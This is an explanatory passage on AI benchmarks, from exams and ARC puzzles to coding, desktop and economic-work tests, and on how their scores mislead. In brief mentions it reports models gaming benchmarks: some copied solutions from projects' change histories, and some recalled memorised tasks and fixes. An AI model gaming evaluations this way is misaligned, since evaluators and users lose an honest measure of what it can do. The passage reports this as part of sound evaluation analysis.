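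Some of the questions got in by chance. If a model solves a question half the time, a single failed attempt is enough to let the question in, and the model may well solve it on the next run. Phan and colleagues attribute the above-zero scores at launch to this kind of noise, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The check used to select questions can also distort comparisons between models. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 7.8% and its o3-mini 13.4%, but some of o1's shortfall comes from the selection, because o1 was part of the check and o3-mini was not. Models left out of the check don't always score higher, though. Grok 2 was also left out and scored only 3.2%.

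Removing solved questions later, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt, also lowers scores, so a result on the reduced set can't be compared with one on the full set.

### Exam marks and professional competence

One of MMLU's medical questions gives the blood calcium and two other test results of a 33-year-old man after surgery for thyroid cancer, and asks which of four vessels the surgeon must have damaged. The question writer has already decided which facts matter and which explanations are worth considering. A doctor on a ward has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to test for, and then act on a conclusion without an answer key to check it against.

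Exams are still useful for licensing doctors because the people who sit them have also spent years in training. A high mark is evidence of knowledge, and in people it tends to come with practical skills that the exam didn't test. A model can get the same mark without that training, so we need separate evidence that it can do the rest of the job. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found a simple example of the gap between stating a rule and applying it. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

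Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions because a program can't grade them reliably. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The models tested at launch often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and their calibration errors (a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) were above 70%. Accuracy scores don't measure this calibration, though a client would care a great deal whether an adviser admits to being unsure.

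Professionals also have to get easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and variants.

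Independent failures would account for much of that drop, since a model that gets one answer right 97% of the time would get four in a row right 89% of the time. But the failures were concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### Puzzles for everyone

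In 2019, the researcher François Chollet began building tests from tasks that are easy for people. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if the system has had unlimited practice at it. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. A fair test should therefore use unfamiliar tasks that need only basic knowledge nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects can move, touch and be counted.

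His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. For instance, every closed shape might turn yellow inside while open shapes stay the same. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong, but the rules usually allow two attempts.

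"Easy for people" mainly describes people as a group. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that, for 790 of the 800 public puzzles, at least one person had found the solution within three attempts. The average participant solved about 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half.

ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs the series, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that changes with the context. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on about 400 people and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60%.

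ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and what each action does by trying things, then reach the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

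### Scores at launch and since

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% on the full set (o1, January 2025) | 44.4% without tools (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on the corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits (March 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
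| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

The November scores come from the ARC Prize foundation's leaderboard, *Results*. Google reported the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but models without tools took slightly longer. Much stronger models have come out since February 2026, but Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses the shorter HLE-Diamond in its index.

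Tier 4 had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected set, so its two scores are only roughly comparable, but the rise is far too large to be explained by this difference. GPT-6 Astra also later solved the last of the 43 problems that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But the mathematicians who wrote these problems already knew the answers and designed them so that a program could check them. Much research involves choosing a question, or proving something without knowing beforehand whether it is true.

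### Does ARC test the learning of new skills?

Scores rose at very different speeds on the three versions of ARC. The first version stayed difficult for AI systems for about five years. In 2024, ARC Prize recorded 5% for GPT-4o and 18% for o1-preview on it, and that year's competition winners reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at over $1,000. By November 2025, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents per puzzle, about a four-hundredth of the price. At least five models now score 98.5%, so the test is saturated.

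AI systems took less than two years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

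A fast rise is consistent with Chollet's claim, since a test of skill acquisition should show rapid gains if models are rapidly getting better at acquiring skills. Several facts suggest that they are. ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. The model's notes also suggest that it was figuring out a new game, as it recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand of its own. Models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% in November, so the achievement isn't unique to OpenAI.

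However, a new puzzle can still be of a familiar type. ARC Prize publishes example puzzles, and developers can train on them and generate many more. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles for the first version. A model trained this way still has to work out each puzzle's rule, but it has already practised finding rules in coloured grids. Under Chollet's definition that practice is experience, but the score isn't adjusted for it.

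The difference in scores between versions is better evidence of what these tests measure than how quickly models came to do well on each one. If ARC-AGI-1 and 2 measured a general ability to learn new skills, models that did well on them should have coped with the games in ARC-AGI-3, as people do, but many did not. On ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. On the same page, ARC Prize itself now describes the first two as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", as opposed to adapting on the fly to a new environment.

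Memory handling may explain part of the score gap of almost 80 points between the second and third versions of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A model that can't recall what it has tried will play badly even if it is good at learning. But memory alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests that the earlier scores partly reflected skill at one type of puzzle.

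People disagree about how far the result on ARC-AGI-3 generalises. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from independent researchers, who attribute the record scores largely to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but doesn't claim it is AGI, because the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

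The time people need also indicates how much learning a task involves. ARC Prize's participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each. GPT-6 Astra can evidently learn tasks of that size from less experience than most people need. No version of ARC has tested anything like learning a trade, which takes a person months or years, with feedback that is late and often ambiguous.

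## What do coding and computer-use tests measure?

Coding tests run the model's program and check what it does, because there are many ways to write a working program. Since 2021 the tasks have grown from single functions to changes that span large software projects, and computer-use tests apply the same method to a whole desktop. Larger tasks are more realistic, but it is harder to write checks for them that accept every good solution and reject every bad one, and much of the dispute over these scores is about the checks.

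### Short functions

In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. Each gives the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one, the function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The grader runs each function on an average of about eight test inputs, and every output must be right.

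Chen and colleagues also gave pass@k its usual formula. The evaluator has the model write n programs for a problem, counts the c programs that pass, and works out the chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. The 70.2% overstates how useful the model is in practice, because a programmer has no hidden tests to show which of the hundred programs works.

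By 2024 the best models solved over 90% of HumanEval on a single attempt, but some of the passing programs were wrong. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many test inputs, and so many more programs failed that the ranking of some models changed. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model does most programming work, which consists of changing code that other people wrote.

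### A repair in a real project

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, turns past repairs to open-source software into tasks. Someone reports a problem in an "issue" on the website GitHub. A developer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and the best model in the original paper solved about 2% of them.

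One task that appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. It works like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue. Django's username check accepts a name that ends in an invisible line break, which it should refuse.
2. The harness gives the model all of Django's code as it stood before the repair. The model has to find the right file and change it. The human repair replaced one symbol at the end of two search patterns. The old symbol also matches just before a final line break, while the new one matches only the very end of the text.
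3. The grader applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the human repair. Here, such a test would try a username with a line break at the end. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the repair, and they check that everything else still works, including ordinary usernames.
4. The model passes only if every test in both sets succeeds.

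Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of model launches. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of its tasks were still faulty.

### How tests go wrong

The hidden tests come from the pull request that solved the issue, so they check one particular change, and a different change that is just as good can fail them. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the pull request fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only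 one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Tests can also accept broken code. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified, so it can miss bugs that a change causes elsewhere. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, a newsletter article, cites a 2026 study that ran the developers' full test suites. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of the changes that SWE-bench had accepted were broken.

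### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes tasks taken from larger and more varied software, for which experts turned rough notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements. To discourage training on the answers, the test uses public projects with restrictive licences and private code from start-ups. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation of Pro.

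| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date of audit | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher making the final call, and separately five engineers per task |
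| Tasks judged faulty | At least 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks. Picking tasks that a model fails raises the share of faulty ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 faulty tasks would exceed Epoch's estimate. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. OpenAI was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it chose tasks that a model tended to fail.

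OpenAI also distrusted the scores because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

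GPT-5 had access to the answers while asking the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The examples are strong evidence that these models were trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected or how many points it added to any model's score.

Few outsiders have checked the February audit. The closest thing to a check is a small part of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR had project maintainers review 31 AI-written changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found wrongly rejected work on only one issue. That seems at odds with OpenAI's result, but METR's sample was small, not random, and limited to three projects. OpenAI also had some interest in dropping a test on which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But it was criticising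 a set it had created itself, and anyone can inspect its examples because the tasks are public.

A LessWrong user separately audited all of SWE-bench Pro, which provides a partial check on OpenAI's audit. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the user put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

The best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could fairly score above about 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks. The leading model must have passed some tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The engineers judged the tests too lenient in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which explains part of this. A model may also guess an unstated requirement, remember the answer or look it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly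 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work than bug repairs. The model works at a command line, where it controls a computer by typing instructions. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. The best systems scored under 65%.

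In one task from the current version, 4.0, the model must build a faster replacement for part of a Python library that compares networks. The replacement must match the original's results on many kinds of network and run at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes the prompt, which lists what the model may leave out and explains how the grader will measure speed. This detail makes the test fair, but it also means the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants, which is a large part of programming for other people.

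Terminal-Bench 3.0 screened its tasks for faults before release by running three kinds of agent on each one. A leading model made an ordinary attempt, an "oracle" agent applied the known solution to confirm that it passes, and a third agent tried to cheat. According to Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, such checks matter because scores don't show whether a task that looks hard is easy to cheat on, or whether a task that no agent solves is unfair.

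For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's makers fixed 19 tasks and removed saturated ones. When the first digit of the version number changes, evaluators have to rerun every model, so scores from versions 2.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable. Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, each worth about 1.5 points, so a lead of two or three points can easily be due to chance. Epoch AI reports each Terminal-Bench score for a specific combination of model and agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI.

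### Would a maintainer merge it?

A change can pass every test even if no maintainer would accept it. To measure how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which were which.

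The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but they rejected others that had passed the tests because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

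The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now. METR found that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this is weak evidence because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release.

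Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to reflect maintainers' judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their grading criteria into "blockers", where a failure would stop a merge, and less serious points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

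Several of the grading methods address the faults in SWE-bench. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names used in the submitted code, so a good solution doesn't fail because it named a function differently. The grader also runs the evaluated model's own tests on the old code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't show that the code was fixed. Other checks limit which files the evaluated model may change and how many lines. Before adding a task, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

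One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output on screen is the same, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the whole change scored zero.

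That rule seems reasonable, and the task does say "every instance". But it resembles the hidden requirements that OpenAI counted as faults in SWE-bench. Such a requirement is fair if a competent developer could infer it from the task and the existing code, and competent developers will sometimes disagree about that.

Version 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, relies more heavily on this kind of inference. A prompt might describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a neighbouring piece of code, and a thorough model should fix both. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and tasks have 43% more blockers. Cognition published these scores at launch, with each model at its best reasoning effort:

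| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Eight models from different developers score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but span 28 points on version 2.0. The two leaders lost about ten points each, while most of the others lost twenty or more. Version 1.1 scores alone make the models look much closer than they are on larger, vaguer tasks. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, so the company doesn't seem to have tilted the new version in its own favour.

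Cognition claims that the original FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because it comes from Cognition's own analysis and the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reproduces Cognition's results. A better check would be to repeat METR's experiment by showing changes that pass FrontierCode to maintainers who didn't help write the criteria. The 68% acceptance rate for human work suggests that even a perfect grader would disagree with these maintainers fairly often.

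### Operating a desktop

OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer as an office worker does. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as a plain-language instruction, a saved copy of a computer with certain files and windows open, and a script that inspects the computer after the model finishes. The model sees screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. A typical instruction is to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent receipts.

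When Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12%. Several developers have since reported above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). These scores measure only accuracy, and the same paper cites a 2025 study which found that agents took longer than people on OSWorld tasks. Epoch estimated in 2025 that a model could do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, so part of the score reflects skill at typing commands.

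OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes. Agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most tasks involve at least two applications or services, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). With tasks this long, an agent can do a great deal correctly and still not finish, so the benchmark reports both partial credit and full completion. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

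partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Published results for OSWorld 2.0 include a score of 72.6%, which counts partial credit, and one of 20.6%, which counts only fully completed tasks. Comparing the two can't show which agent is better or how much agents have improved. An agent could score 72.6% in partial credit by finishing 72.6% of the tasks and earning no credit on the rest, or by earning 72.6% of the credit on every task and finishing none. Likewise, an agent that finishes 20.6% of the tasks could have a partial-credit score anywhere from 20.6% to almost 100%. If both scores came from the same set of runs, the agent would have earned about 65% of the credit on the tasks it left unfinished.

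The set of tasks has to match as well. *RSIAgent* reports results on 82 tasks that run offline, not on all 108.

Coding tests can show the same gap. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved the most tasks, at 56%, but that failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Such an attempt may save weeks of work for a developer who can find and fix the remaining faults, but someone who plans to use the program without checking it needs to know how often the model solves a task fully.

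## How is economically valuable work tested?

Most paid work produces something that no test program can check, such as a sales forecast, a legal memo or an animated advertisement. Designers of economic benchmarks therefore collect tasks from people who do the job, then have experts or language models judge the AI system's output. In papers published in October 2025, the best model nearly matched professionals on one such benchmark, while the best agent completed one project in forty on another.

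### GDPval

The designer of such a test has to choose which work to cover, get examples from practitioners, decide what the worker must hand in, and find someone who can judge its quality. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, OpenAI picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify these occupations, it had GPT-4o label every task listed for each occupation in a US government database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

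Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them and bases its headline scores on this subset. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a prospective client. It receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and submits an Excel file. Someone from the same occupation compares this file with one by a human expert, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for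 a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6% wins or ties. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top score at 74%, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% and tying 14%. A model whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' would win as often as it lost, so its wins and ties together would be a little over 50%. Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below parity and GPT-5.2 Pro clearly above it.

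Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from work that freelancers had already finished. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI hired 358 people on the freelance platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After filtering, the benchmark had 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long the work took and what it cost. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

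One brief asks for an engagement ring to be redesigned with a differently shaped stone. The agent gets a photo and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images in two colours of gold. For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether they satisfy the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

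The designers first tried detailed rubrics but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They settled on a single overall judgement, which takes about 11 minutes.

When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched, the commercial AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also leads the table on Scale AI's RLI page. A ring Fable 5 made looked much better than earlier attempts, but a client still wouldn't have accepted it because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

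### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The scoring rules don't explain much of this difference, because both benchmarks give credit for work at least as good as a professional's.

The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the model produces text or office files. Remote Labor Index projects mostly call for 3D models, video, audio or graphic design, and AI models were much weaker at these. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. One agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

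Project length alone seems a poor explanation for the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline within the Remote Labor Index. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional.

The starting score was low partly because, according to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the mid-2026 results, each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work before submission. These changes must account for some of the rise to 15.8%, but they can't account for all of it, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the designers had extended the time limit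 and installed more software.

### Elo ratings

When nearly every agent fails nearly every project, success rates can't separate them well. Evaluators can still judge which of two failed attempts is closer to what the client wanted, and then turn many such judgements into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a comparison is:

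P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.562, or 64%. A lead of 200 points means winning 76% of the time, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. The evaluator chooses the ratings whose predictions best fit all the observed results.

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the human professionals' rating at 1,000. On that scale, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. The 98-point difference predicts that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. Manus automated 2.5% of the projects and Gemini 0.8%, or six projects against two, which is too few to be confident that Manus is better. The Elo ratings also take all the failures into account, but a higher rating doesn't show that any client would accept the work.

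Elo also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Graders may not follow this pattern if they care more about accuracy in one comparison and appearance in another. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the better model for a client depends on which matters more to them.

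### Tests in simulated offices

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model only the files it needs. Employees usually have to find the files themselves, and several newer tests include that search. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI development. Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a project for an invented or real company. They took roles such as partner and analyst, exchanged emails and produced spreadsheets and slides. These projects became 33 simulated workplaces, each with applications for mail, chat, documents and other work, and with an average of 166 files. The experts then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to complete in these workplaces.

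In one short example, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimals. It has to find the implied share price in one financial model and the earnings per share in another file, then divide the price by the earnings. Like this one, 88% of the tasks need only a written reply. The rest require the agent to create or edit a file.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
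|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Source | Professionals wrote them from experience | Freelancers' past projects | Professionals wrote them after acting out a project |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1.8 hours (estimate) |
| Grader | Experts comparing two deliverables | Trained evaluators comparing two deliverables | Language model with a rubric |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
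| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

APEX-Agents now has a version 1.1, which *AutoSwarm* (2026) uses for its investment-banking tasks. Published results may not be directly comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard runs models at maximum reasoning effort with the latest versions of the simulated applications, and other researchers often don't.

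The work tests in the Artificial Analysis index use three scoring rules. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks spread over four simulated business projects. It gives each model a combined Elo rating based on pairwise comparisons of task success (measured with a rubric), analytical quality and presentation. A model can therefore raise its score by presenting the same analysis better.

AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which an agent operates business software by sending commands directly to each program. An agent that completed four of five equally weighted objectives would score 80%, but it would score zero if it also broke a guardrail. This penalty makes sense for unattended work, where one harmful action can outweigh several completed objectives.

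GDP.pdf's 100 questions come from ten professional domains. The model answers them without tools, and an all-or-nothing rubric decides whether each answer counts.

### All-or-nothing rubrics

Requiring a model to meet every criterion lowers scores sharply, because each added criterion is another chance to fail. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies a four-item rubric 81% of the time and a ten-item rubric about 60% of the time. Muse Wonder Full's 33% on GDP.pdf would be consistent with meeting each of ten criteria about 90% of the time.

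Real criteria are rarely independent. On APEX-Agents, where the average rubric has about four criteria, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, it would have passed about 2% of the tasks, but it passed 24%. This is partly because some tasks have a single criterion and some are much easier than others. Several criteria can also depend on the same spreadsheet figure, so an answer may meet or fail them all together.

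Vidgen and colleagues defend the strict rule by saying that their experts included only essential criteria, so an answer that misses one is incomplete. For training models, they prefer the average share of criteria met, because it rewards partial progress. But a contract review that catches four of five risky clauses saves a lawyer little time if she has to reread the whole contract to find the fifth.

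### Clear instructions and absent colleagues

In all three benchmarks in the table, the model receives one message, works alone and hands in a result. It can't ask what the client meant or show a draft. OpenAI's GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, customer service and project management. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the index, acknowledge that an AI system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

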